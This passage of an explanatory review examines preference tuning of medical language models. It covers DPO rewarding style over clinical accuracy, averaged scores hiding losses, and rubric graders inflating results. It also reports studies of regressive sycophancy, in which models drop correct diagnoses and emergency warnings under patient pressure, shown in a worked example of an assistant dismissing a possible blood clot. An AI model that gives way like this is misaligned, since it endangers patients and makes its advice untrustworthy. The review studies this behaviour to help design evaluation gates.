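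A forced choice can turn a slight but consistent advantage into a large majority, so the 51–26 split makes the two models look further apart than the ratings do. The doctors also found unsupported or irrelevant content more often in the SFT answers (18.6% against 15.0%), although with 100 cases that gap could easily be due to chance. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in September. They add that only two specialists did the reviewing, that their agreement was marginal, and that the findings on clinical quality are exploratory. They also state that no test cases were in the tuning data, which the preprint had left unclear.

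The automatic scores are also limited because they measure agreement with one clinic's decisions, not whether patients became pregnant. Liu and colleagues note that several stimulation protocols may suit the same patient and that the choice varies with the physician's preference, so a model can lose marks for a good plan that differs from the recorded one. The doctors' choices support this, since they picked the recorded plan as the best answer less than a quarter of the time.

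The GRPO comparison suggests that training on final answers can have unintended effects on the rest of the response. The reward did not score the reasoning, and the doctors liked the reasoning slightly less after training. This would matter to a clinic that relies on the explanation to catch mistakes, but it might not matter to one that reads only the final recommendation.

### Small gains, no gains and a loss

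In other studies, DPO changed very little. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (Corbeil, Dada and colleagues, 2025) describes MediPhi, a 3.8-billion-parameter clinical model from Microsoft. The average score across 12 clinical datasets rose from 36.5 for the original Phi-3.5, before any medical training, to 43.0 by the end of SFT and 43.4 after DPO. According to the abstract, SFT and DPO brought an average gain of 18.9%, but that figure covers the whole rise from 36.5 to 43.4, most of which came before DPO. When the researchers applied the same two steps to Phi-3.5 without the additional medical pretraining, the average was 42.2 both before and after DPO.

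MediPhi's average score rose slightly after preference tuning, with gains on eight tasks, losses on two and no change on two. The largest gains, of 2.2 points each, were in assigning diagnostic codes to discharge letters and in extracting social details such as employment and housing from notes. Scores fell for listing a patient's problems (26.9 to 26.0) and for finding the sentence in a clinical note that contains an error (35.0 to 34.4). The drop in error-finding is slightly surprising, because the tuning data paired each of about 130,000 good answers with a version into which GPT-4o had inserted a subtle flaw. But the flaws included wordiness, awkward style and spelling mistakes as well as factual errors, so only part of the training concerned clinical content.

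Two further studies show that a model can get better at ranking answers without getting better at producing them. *MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. Tuning sharply widened the gap between the probabilities the model gave to correct and incorrect answers but changed its accuracy only a little. This can happen because widening the gap doesn't improve accuracy when the model already gives the correct answer a higher probability.

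After preference tuning, *StethoLM* (2026), a model that interprets recordings of heart and lung sounds, preferred the chosen answer in 78% of pairs, but its accuracy on test cases fell from 47.8% to 45.9%. The researchers had ranked candidate answers by BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. "Mild wheeze" and "severe wheeze" are very similar as text, and the researchers suspect that BERTScore favored answers that sounded plausible but left out details such as severity or location.

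In the broadest comparison, *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine versions of DPO on two models that read medical images, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. As a control, they also gave each model further SFT on the same 10,000 instructions they used to build the preference pairs. This separates the benefit of preference pairs from the benefit of more training.

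All nine DPO versions improved answers to questions about images, but SFT alone did nearly as well. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.0% with SFT and to between 39.0% and 42.0% with DPO. No version was best on every writing task. One version, which used false answers written by GPT-4o as the rejected examples, made LLaVA-Med's image captions more complete (they covered 12.2% of the reference statements, up from 9.1%) but its chest X-ray reports less complete (11.0%, down from 15.8%).

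Kim and colleagues also checked LLaVA-Med's captions by hand. Before tuning, 90% of the captions they examined misread the image. One DPO version reduced severe misreadings to 50% of captions but raised minor ones from 7.5% to about 30%, so about 80% of captions were still wrong. This is still a worthwhile change if minor misreadings do less harm, but an error count that ignored severity would show little of the improvement. A model trained on pairs designed around the most common kinds of misreading did 3.6% better on image questions than the best of the nine standard versions.

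### How DPO can reward style

Two chest X-ray reports may differ only in whether a shadow lies in the left lung or the right. A radiologist comparing them would look at that one word, but DPO receives only the verdict that one report is better than the other. Its score for a report is a sum over all the tokens:

r(y) = β Σ log( π(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens) )

where y_t is the token at position t. Making the word "left" 20 times as likely adds about 3 to the sum (before multiplying by β). Making each of 30 ordinary words about 10% more likely adds about the same. Both changes reduce the loss equally, and nothing in the formula favours the one that corrects the report.

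Preference tuning can change a model's style without correcting its clinical errors. Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers often use the reference answer from the supervised fine-tuning data as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. References are usually short and structured, while models write longer explanations. This difference in style is much the same in every pair, but the clinical error varies from case to case, and correcting it requires reading the medical image properly. Imitating the style of the references is therefore the easier way to reduce the loss.

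*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found that after DPO on such pairs, a model's answers became as short as the references but no more accurate, even though it ranked more of the pairs correctly. In one example, the untuned model correctly answered that the angles between the diaphragm and the ribs looked normal, a sign that no fluid had collected there. After tuning, it answered the same question with just "No".

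The researchers also had three tuned models score the same set of chest X-ray reports, and noted which model gave the most reward to the medical words in each report. If the methods were equivalent, each would come first in a third of the reports. On correct reports, standard DPO came first in 14.0%, MMedPO, a variant that gives more weight to clinically important pairs, in 27.0%, and the researchers' own method, FIRE-MPO, in 59.0%. On non-medical words the three were nearly level, with DPO slightly ahead at 36.2%. These figures rank the methods against one another, so they do not mean that DPO puts only 14% of its reward on medical words. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) similarly criticizes DPO for mixing up important findings in a report with clinically irrelevant wording.

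FIRE-MPO changes both the pairs and the loss. To make a pair, another language model takes the tuned model's own answer and edits as few words as possible. If the answer is wrong, the corrected version becomes the preferred one. If it is right, the editor introduces a plausible error and that version becomes the rejected one. Either way, the two answers have the same style and length. The loss then counts only the phrases that differ:

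L = −E[ log σ( R(v, y_w) − R(v, y_l) ) + γ log σ( R(v′, y_l) − R(v′, y_w) ) ] + α · KL

R is the DPO score summed over only those phrases, v is the image, and v′ is a copy with noise covering the area the question is about. The second term reverses the preference, which penalizes the model for giving the right answer when the noise hides the evidence. The KL term keeps the model close to its starting point, as in RLHF, and α and γ set the weights of the two added terms.

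On HuatuoGPT-Vision, the average score across image questions and chest X-ray reports was 61.2 before tuning, 64.5 after DPO and 69.7 after FIRE-MPO. On Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, the scores were 63.2, 62.7 and 67.4. Further tests on SLAKE, a set of image questions, measured the effects of the pairs and the loss separately. Standard DPO with reference-style pairs scored 62.0. The edited pairs alone raised this to 64.3, the new loss alone raised it to 63.8, and the two together raised it to 68.1. Removing the KL term lowered the score for chest X-ray reports from 80.7 to 58.4.

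The repair looks promising, but the evidence for it is limited. All the scores are automatic, and the model that judged the answers to image questions also helped build the training pairs. On a second set of image questions, pairs in the reference style did better than pairs in the model's own style (61.2% against 58.1%). The method also needs a person or model to identify the wrong words. This is feasible when a question has a known answer, but it would be harder for the clinics' messages, where the fault in Draft A is a missing sentence.

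### What an average can hide

The infertility study's reported average accuracy fell by only 0.65 points after DPO, from 76.69% to 76.04%. That average covers infertility type, treatment strategy and stimulation protocol, but leaves out the initial diagnosis. When the share of cases with at least one correct diagnosis is added as a fourth component, the average falls by 12 points, from 79.4% to 67.4%.

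An average can also hide changes in the measures it includes. DPO lowered Qwen3-VL's overall score by half a point, but within SLAKE, accuracy on closed questions (such as those with a yes-or-no answer) rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on open questions fell from 56.2% to 50.8%. In the infertility study, GRPO made the model better at choosing a treatment strategy overall but worse at recognising patients who had received a standard sperm injection, with the share it identified falling from 63.5% to 54.2%. The relevant facts about the male partner were mostly in free-text notes.

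The studies do not establish that preference tuning generally improves or generally harms clinical decisions. They mostly used small models and automatic scores, and none followed patients. They do show that the effect on one task does not reliably predict the effect on another, even within the same model. Results also do not reliably carry over between models, as the urgency scores for Llama and Mistral show.

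This matters most when the dangerous cases are rare. Suppose the clinics test their assistant on 1,000 messages, of which 20 describe an emergency. Before tuning, it handles 19 of the emergencies and 882 of the other messages correctly, for an overall score of 90.1%. After tuning, it handles only 9 of the emergencies but 911 of the other messages correctly. The overall score rises to 92.0%, even though missed emergencies increase from 1 to 11.

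## Does preference tuning make medical models agree with patients' mistakes?

A model can answer a medical question correctly and then drop the answer when the user objects, which researchers call regressive sycophancy. The studies of tuned models described so far asked each question once, so they could not have detected it. In several 2026 studies that did apply pressure, models dropped correct medical answers in under 1% to over 80% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. A study that tested three small models at each stage of training found that most of the problem was there before preference tuning began, although many researchers blame preference tuning for it.

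### Giving way and updating

Suppose the patient with the swollen calf is writing directly to an assistant. It tells her that the swelling could be a blood clot and that she should be seen today. She replies that she can't face another day in hospital and that the problem is surely a pulled muscle. The assistant repeats its advice. She asks what else could explain the swelling, leaving clots aside, and adds that her sister also thinks it's a strain. The assistant now agrees that a strain is the most likely cause, recommends ice and rest, and suggests seeing a doctor if the leg is no better in a week.

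Her messages follow a pattern that Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave to a simulated patient called the Diagnosis Avoider. This patient objects to the consequences of a diagnosis, asks for an explanation that excludes it, and finally cites someone she trusts. None of this has much bearing on whether she has a clot, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of a clot afterwards = odds before × P(statement | clot) / P(statement | no clot)

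Suppose one in five patients with her history has a clot. If 60% of patients with a clot would insist they have only a pulled muscle, and 65% of patients without one would, her insistence lowers the probability of a clot from 20% to about 19%. If she instead reported a clear ultrasound, and the scan misses 5% of clots and is clear in 95% of legs without one, the probability would fall from 20% to about 1%. The assistant should change its advice if she reports the clear scan, but not if she only insists.

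A fair test of sycophancy keeps the clinical facts fixed while increasing the pressure on the model to agree. Otherwise, the model might sensibly change its diagnosis because of new information.

### How often medical models give way

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, with 1.2 million trials on five open models. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of health questions with answers from the US National Institutes of Health, and paired each with a plausible false claim that a physician had checked. They varied who the user claimed to be, whether the user cited invented evidence, whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer, and when the false claim appeared.

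The models switched to a false claim in 6.99% of trials when the user challenged a correct answer, but endorsed the claim in only 2.53% when it came with the original question. A test that puts the patient's mistake in the opening question could therefore miss much of the problem. Access to the verified answer reduced switching surprisingly little, from 7.80% to 6.30% of trials in which the user challenged the models.

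The rates behind these averages differed widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B gave way to 0.41% of challenges and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B to 14.12%. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, but its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 480. The rate varied even more by type of question. With both kinds of trial combined, it was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, and between 1.8% and 5.5% for every other category. Users who claimed to be physicians succeeded in 9.01% of challenges, compared with 5.05% for laypeople. An assistant for clinicians may therefore be less likely to correct a doctor's mistake than a patient's.

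Manoranjan and colleagues found much higher rates in longer arguments about diagnosis. They gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then argued for a wrong diagnosis over three messages. The models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. When the patient's diagnosis was a close alternative to the right answer, the models ranked it first in 32.1% of conversations.

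The 23.2% includes conversations in which the model's first diagnosis was already wrong, so not all of it is regressive sycophancy. Accuracy measures the damage more directly. On the cases drawn from medical licensing exams, it fell by 11 to 32 percentage points after the patient argued for a close alternative diagnosis.

How often models adopted a patient's belief depended heavily on the patient's manner. They did so in 43.0% of conversations with a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three kinds of patient who named a diagnosis. Some of that difference could be reasonable updating, since a long illness that several doctors have failed to explain is a small piece of clinical history. That reason does not apply to a patient who voiced doubt without suggesting an alternative, yet models changed their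 leading diagnosis in 65.0% of those conversations.

The two commercial models did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a close alternative diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, the rates were 0% and 2.8%, while Gemma-3-27B accepted the invented disease half the time. But GPT-5.6 Luna often moved to a third diagnosis, and it changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative. Medical training may help, since MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma, changed its diagnosis in 48.3% of those conversations, compared with 79.2% for the original. This comparison covers all of MedGemma's medical training, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

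Some of these changes may be random, since a model can change its answer whenever the wording of a prompt changes. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, tried to subtract such changes. They gave models multiple-choice medical questions, then repeated each one with a nudge towards a wrong option ("I think the correct answer is x"). Their adjusted score is

S_a = max(0, S_r − C / (n − 1)), with C = (n − 1) / (n − 2) × erratic changes / all changes

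Here n is the number of options and S_r is the share of nudges that changed an initially correct answer to the suggested option. An erratic change is a switch to a wrong option that the user did not suggest.

The correction assumes that random changes fall equally on all the wrong options. Suppose a model gets 1,000 nudges on four-option questions it first answered correctly, and 130 answers move to the suggested option while 20 move to the other two wrong ones. That is about 10 random changes per option, so about 10 of the 130 were probably random too, which leaves 120 of 1,000, a score of 12%. The published formula gives about 6% because it divides the erratic changes by the 150 changed answers instead of all 1,000. In practice, the correction lowered most of the published scores by only one to three points, so the error probably makes little difference to the main results.

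| Model | Adjusted score, plain nudge | Adjusted score, "I am a medical expert" | Fall in accuracy with the expert claim (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 19.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 19.3 |

Most of these models resisted the plain nudge but not the claim of expertise. (The paper's text puts GPT-5.2 at 0.05 or below in both conditions, but its 11-point loss in accuracy fits the table better.) The effect largely disappeared when Christophe and colleagues moved the claim from the user's message to the system prompt, which told the model it was assisting a medical expert. The clinics could therefore get a reassuring result by testing their assistant with the expert's role in the system prompt, then deploy it where users state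 that role in their messages.

The highest rates of giving in to users come from models that read medical images. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four open models yes-or-no questions about scans, then had a scripted user insist on the opposite answer up to ten times. The models abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the models were small (at most 8 billion parameters) and a yes-or-no question leaves only one answer to switch to.

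In some of these conversations, the user also attached a fake prescription that supported the wrong answer. In 915 of them, a model dismissed the prescription and still gave the correct answer, but in 40% of those it later changed its answer. Dismissing bad evidence therefore does not show that a model's final advice will be safe.

An earlier paper, *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), studied requests rather than diagnoses. Manoranjan and colleagues cite it as evidence that models comply with illogical requests about drugs.

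### Where the habit comes from

Preference tuning is the standard explanation for why models agree with users' mistakes. Christophe and colleagues write that it makes models more helpful but also rewards agreement with the user over factual accuracy, because reward models have difficulty distinguishing correct answers from ones that only look correct. They draw on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user. For example, a patient who is sure she has pulled a muscle may well give a higher rating to a reply that confirms it.

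Parts of this account are well supported. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured agreement over correction on a sizeable minority of questions. The account also fits OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025. But evidence that rewards favour agreement does not show how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from preference tuning.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three families of open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from every main stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Its three tests measured how often a model dropped a correct answer, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it flattered or avoided challenging people who asked for personal advice.

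In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Some of the larger increases came at other stages. In OLMo 3, agreement with the user's opinions rose by 2.2 points during preference tuning, then by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

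The test of whether models drop their answers when contradicted is the most relevant to medicine. It used 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions from MedQuAD. Another model wrote the rebuttals, which ranged from a bare contradiction to an invented journal article. The rebuttal came after the model's answer in half the trials and before the question in the rest.

| Before → after preference tuning | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
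|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, all questions | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Right to wrong, mathematics | 37.0% → 30.7% | 46.9% → 53.5% | 27.6% → 23.0% |
| Right to wrong, medical | 86.0% → 83.5% | 86.7% → 82.2% | 79.6% → 69.9% |
| Wrong to right, medical | 85.5% → 82.1% | 85.3% → 77.0% | 84.7% → 82.4% |

The combined rate fell in two families and rose in OLMo 3, but that rise came entirely from the mathematics problems. On medical questions, preference tuning lowered the rate in all three families. Only the fall in Tülu 3 is clear, because the confidence intervals for the other two overlap.

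The very high medical rates warrant some caution. Ping and colleagues drew on the same question bank and found a rate of about 7%, but their models were much larger, and they counted an answer only if it moved to the user's false claim. Yang and colleagues counted any change from correct to incorrect and did not subtract random changes. A free-text answer about a disease can lose marks on a second attempt for many reasons, so some of the recorded changes may have had little to do with the user's pressure.

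Yang and colleagues looked for where the habit might have come from. They identified a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly the training data produced it. The pattern was about as strong in SFT data as in preference data, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. This evidence is weaker than the test scores. One of the datasets that produced the pattern most strongly includes an arithmetic problem about a Mr. Johnson taking his children to the swimming pool, which suggests that the pattern partly reflects a cheerful tone or the presence of named people.

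The same analysis partly supported the standard account. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data showed the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so the pairs did favour agreement to some degree. Preference tuning may also have had an indirect effect. Much of the SFT data came from larger commercial models that had already been preference-tuned, and a small model that imitates their answers could pick up their sycophancy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

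A bigger gap is that the study did not test the kind of preferences the standard account is about. The names of the preference datasets, such as "llm_judged" and "multiturn_synthetic_context", suggest that other models wrote or judged many of the pairs. Such pairs may favour agreement less than people do when they rate answers about their own beliefs. The results show that a model can be highly sycophantic before preference tuning and that tuning need not make it worse, but not that a developer could safely tune a medical assistant on patients' ratings.

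Both findings are consistent with the formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which tuning can raise or lower a trait but usually has little effect on one that is already very common. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference tuning. Because that rate had little room to rise, the result is weak evidence that the preferences were harmless. A model that started with a low rate might respond quite differently to the same data.

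### Why a gate needs an absolute limit

A test that only compares the tuned model with its predecessor would miss sycophancy that was already there. SmolLM3 would pass on medical questions because its sycophancy rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5%, yet it would still abandon more than four in five of its correct answers under pressure. The test therefore also needs an absolute limit. The clinics might require that the assistant withdraw a correct emergency warning in no more than 2% of test conversations, regardless of the earlier version's rate.

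Comparing the tuned version with the earlier one is still useful because, if the rate rose from 0.4% to 1.8%, the assistant would meet the 2% limit while withdrawing more than four times as many warnings as before. Under both criteria, the tuned version has to stay under the limit and be no worse than the earlier version, within a statistical margin fixed in advance. A model that fails the absolute limit may need changes to its SFT data, since cleaning up the clinicians' votes would not remove behavior learned before preference tuning.

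An absolute limit means little unless the clinics also fix the test used to measure it. Results from two studies that used the same question bank differed by a factor of ten or more, and a single model's result can change when the user claims expertise or merely expresses doubt. The clinics would need to set the number of messages, the kinds of user and the mix of questions before testing. They should include a patient who simply disagrees, and count every case where the model withdraws correct advice, even if it switches to an answer the patient never suggested. Running the same conversations with a neutral follow-up question would show how often the advice changes without pressure.

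The gate must also check that the assistant still revises its answers when given a good reason, because a model that never revised an answer would have a perfect sycophancy score. The bottom row of the table shows how often the models dropped wrong medical answers when users corrected them. Before preference tuning, SmolLM3 followed the user about equally often whether the user was wrong (86.0%) or right (85.5%), and tuning barely changed that. Tülu 3 became more selective after tuning, following wrong users 9.7 points less often but right users only 2.3 points less often. The clinics could test for this with the conversation in which the patient reports a clear ultrasound, where an assistant would fail if it ignored the scan and repeated its original warning.

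## Are tuned medical assistants checked against clinical quality today?

Developers test tuned assistants on graded health questions. OpenAI's recent system cards (the technical reports it releases with its models) compare each new version's health scores with those of earlier versions. But their health sections do not give a minimum score for release, compare the model with its checkpoint from just before preference tuning, or report what happened to patients.

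### What developers publish

OpenAI's main health test is HealthBench, in which a model grader scores answers to realistic health conversations against rubrics written by physicians. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench Hard contains the more difficult questions, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians.

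The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, *GPT-5.6* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (all 2026). Information about the physician panel comes from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and information about the October update comes from Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). "Not checked" means the company's own documents may hold the answer.

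| Version | Published health tests | Compared with | Pass mark | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | HealthBench, simulated mental-health conversations, physician panel | Earlier Instant models, physicians' own answers | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, August 2026 | HealthBench, simulated mental-health conversations | GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant | Not published | Not published |
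| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | HealthBench, simulated mental-health conversations | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-6 Luna, update of 29 October 2026 | HealthBench, MentalHealthBench | Version of 7 October | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | HealthBench Professional, in OpenAI's launch figures | GPT-6 Astra | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google's medical models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

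Scores from different companies are hard to compare. According to LLM Reference, a benchmark-tracking site, OpenAI's HealthBench scoring does not match the scoring in Anthropic's system cards. Vellum reports that the launch figures for Astra listed scores on HealthBench Professional of 63.4 for Astra and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI raised two of Anthropic's scores on that test after publication. OpenAI later corrected a misconfigured test of its own model, and its card now gives Astra 64.7. A gate with a one-point margin could have produced different results before and after that correction.

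A model's name does not always identify the version tested. Two releases called GPT-5.6 Luna scored 55.7 and 44.1 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI gave the lower-scoring August version to free users of ChatGPT, so a patient who looked up the higher score would have expected too much. Some of the gap may come from how long each version reasons before it answers.

Newer versions do not always score higher. On the same test, OpenAI reports 37.6 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 35.7 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 32.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. It recalculated the older scores in May 2026, so it may not have known about the decline when it released those models. A rule that no version may score below its predecessor would have flagged GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant.

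OpenAI's physician panel is better evidence of quality than a model grader's score. One group of physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 answers from this group and several models. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the first group's on every criterion and found that the model missed fewer warning signs and referrals. OpenAI's post does not say whether the reviewers knew who wrote each answer, which can affect ratings.

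OpenAI also monitors live health conversations, and says that the share of answers with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. That is a large improvement on a measure close to real use. But checking for false statements would probably not catch the problem with Draft A, which discusses ibuprofen and never mentions a clot, because every statement in it could be true.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 before and after an update to how it handles mental distress. OpenAI developed the update with more than 170 mental-health experts and says it cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. This is close to the comparison a gate needs, although the earlier version had already been through preference tuning.

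These scores cover only the models, and a health product adds other parts. ChatGPT Health, for example, can read a user's medical records and smartwatch data, and either could change its advice. Sada El-Balad's *ChatGPT Health يصل إلى أندرويد والكمبيوتر.. إليك أبرز المزايا والقيود* reports that OpenAI says the service is not for clinical use, diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's product for hospitals and clinics has a different purpose. In *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, OpenAI promises "improved clinical answers" and agents that operate healthcare software.

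### Why developers rely on rubrics

Developers have good reasons to test with rubrics. OpenAI's documents and press reports list seven versions of ChatGPT's everyday model between March and October 2026. A patient trial could hardly have recruited its participants before the next version came out, but a developer can run HealthBench's 5,000 conversations on every candidate model.

Rubrics also cover situations that a single clinic seldom sees, and physicians can read the criteria and object to them, which they can't do with a bare vote for one of two drafts. Rubrics make good use of scarce expertise, because a physician writes a criterion once and a model grader can apply it to any number of answers. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that it turns their feedback into rubrics and other evaluation criteria.

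### What research papers test

Researchers often publish scores from before and after tuning, a comparison missing from OpenAI's cards. The six papers below, from 2025 and 2026, all include both sets of scores. They are not a random sample, since the first five are the studies already described. None of the six followed patients or set a pass mark for release.

| Study | What the tuned model did | How it was scored |
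|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues | Exam questions, summaries, message triage | Physicians for the exam answers, GPT-4 for the summaries, one physician's labels for triage |
| Liu and colleagues | Infertility diagnosis and treatment | Agreement with clinic records; doctors did not review the DPO version |
| Corbeil and colleagues | Twelve clinical text tasks | Automatic scores |
| Kim and colleagues | Image questions, captions and X-ray reports | Automatic scores and a hand check of some captions |
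| Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues | Image questions and X-ray reports | Automatic scores |
| Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign* | Health conversations and medical questions | Mostly model graders |

Physicians graded the preference-tuned model's answers in only one of the six, and there only for one task.

### ClinAlign: from clinicians' votes to a reward

Lyu and colleagues started with 103,575 questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers and a record of which one a user preferred. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical questions, and three physicians voted on each pair of answers. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs, which means that any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. They agreed with the original users less often, on 60–64% of pairs. Tuning a model on the users' votes would therefore have taught it somewhat different preferences from the physicians'.

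GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria for a good answer, based on the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician corrected the draft and another audited it, for up to three rounds. For the message about the swollen calf, the criteria might include naming a blood clot as a possible cause and telling the patient to be seen that day. The rubric gives reasons, which a vote does not, but they begin as GPT-5.1's guess at why the physicians preferred that answer.

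The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on this work, which cost $15,173, or about $2 per question. If those hours include the voting, each question got a little over five minutes for three votes, at least one correction and at least one audit. That is about a minute per step, which leaves little time to notice a missing criterion.

To extend the method without paying for more rubrics, the researchers worked with physicians to condense the existing rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Under one principle, for possible emergencies, the assistant should calmly explain how serious the situation could be and say when and where to seek care. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions.

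Training used GRPO with eight answers per question, and another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer against the rubric. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Rubrics used as the reward | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
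| Corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
| Written from the principles, with more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 61.3 |

These are large gains for a small model. A version with 30 billion parameters rose from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench Hard, slightly above OpenAI's o3 (31.6) and slightly below the medical model Baichuan-M2 (34.7).

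On HealthBench Hard, 16.0 of the 17.7 points of improvement came from draft rubrics that no physician had corrected, though the drafts already reflected the physicians' votes. The corrections added about 4 points on HealthBench as a whole and 7 on reasoning, but the safety score fell by almost 4. Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' supervision makes urgent referrals more consistent, but the safety scores do not support this. The results come without confidence intervals, so differences of this size could be noise.

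Training on medical rubrics quadrupled the model's creative-writing score, even though the rubrics contain nothing about fiction. Much of the training therefore probably taught general habits, such as following the request closely and covering more points. The researchers also think that instruction-following improved, and they acknowledge that the method did little for reasoning. Length could have contributed to the higher score, because longer answers tend to satisfy more criteria and the main results do not adjust for length.

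### When the reward is also the test

A pilot experiment in the same paper shows how testing a model on its training questions can overstate its improvement. The researchers split HealthBench into 3,000 questions for training and 2,000 held back for testing. GPT-5.1 answered the training questions with access to the official rubrics, and the small model learned to imitate those answers. The small model's score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions, but it showed no lasting improvement on the held-back questions.

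New questions solve only part of the problem, because the grader can also be wrong. Suppose one of the clinics' criteria is that a reply says when to seek care, and the model grader gives the point for "get in touch if it gets worse". Training makes that phrase common because it easily earns the point. If the same grader scores the test, replies containing the phrase will get the point on every new question too. A physician would mark it wrong for the patient with the swollen calf, who needs to come in today.

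A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. Let the grader's score for an answer be

s = q + e

where q is the answer's true quality and e is the grader's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, then choosing answers for their high scores improves quality by

gain in q = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²) × gain in s

where σ_q² and σ_e² are the variances of quality and error. Suppose both variances are 1 and the assistant sends the best-scoring of eight drafts. The score rises by about 2.0 points on average, but quality rises by only 1.0. The same grader would report the full 2.0, and a grader with unrelated errors would report 1.0. If half of the second grader's error variance were shared with the first, as might happen with two similar language models, it would report about 1.5.

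ClinAlign's main training runs used neither HealthBench's questions nor its rubrics, but its training still overlaps with the test in two ways. First, the researchers chose Qwen3-32B as the training grader partly because it agreed with HealthBench's usual grader, GPT-4.1, on 87.6% of 11,446 judgements about HealthBench answers. That is a sensible way to choose an accurate grader, but any mistakes the two models share would raise both the reward and the test score. Second, the instructions for drafting rubrics asked for qualities that HealthBench rewards, such as safety and completeness. The gains on HealthBench are therefore probably partly real, but larger than physicians would find if they graded the answers themselves.

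Outsiders cannot tell how much training and evaluation overlap for commercial models. OpenAI says it uses physicians' feedback both to shape ChatGPT's responses and to create evaluation criteria, but it does not say whether any of the same rubrics serve as training rewards. It keeps some held-out tests private and reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on those tests much better than gains on the older HealthBench versions have.

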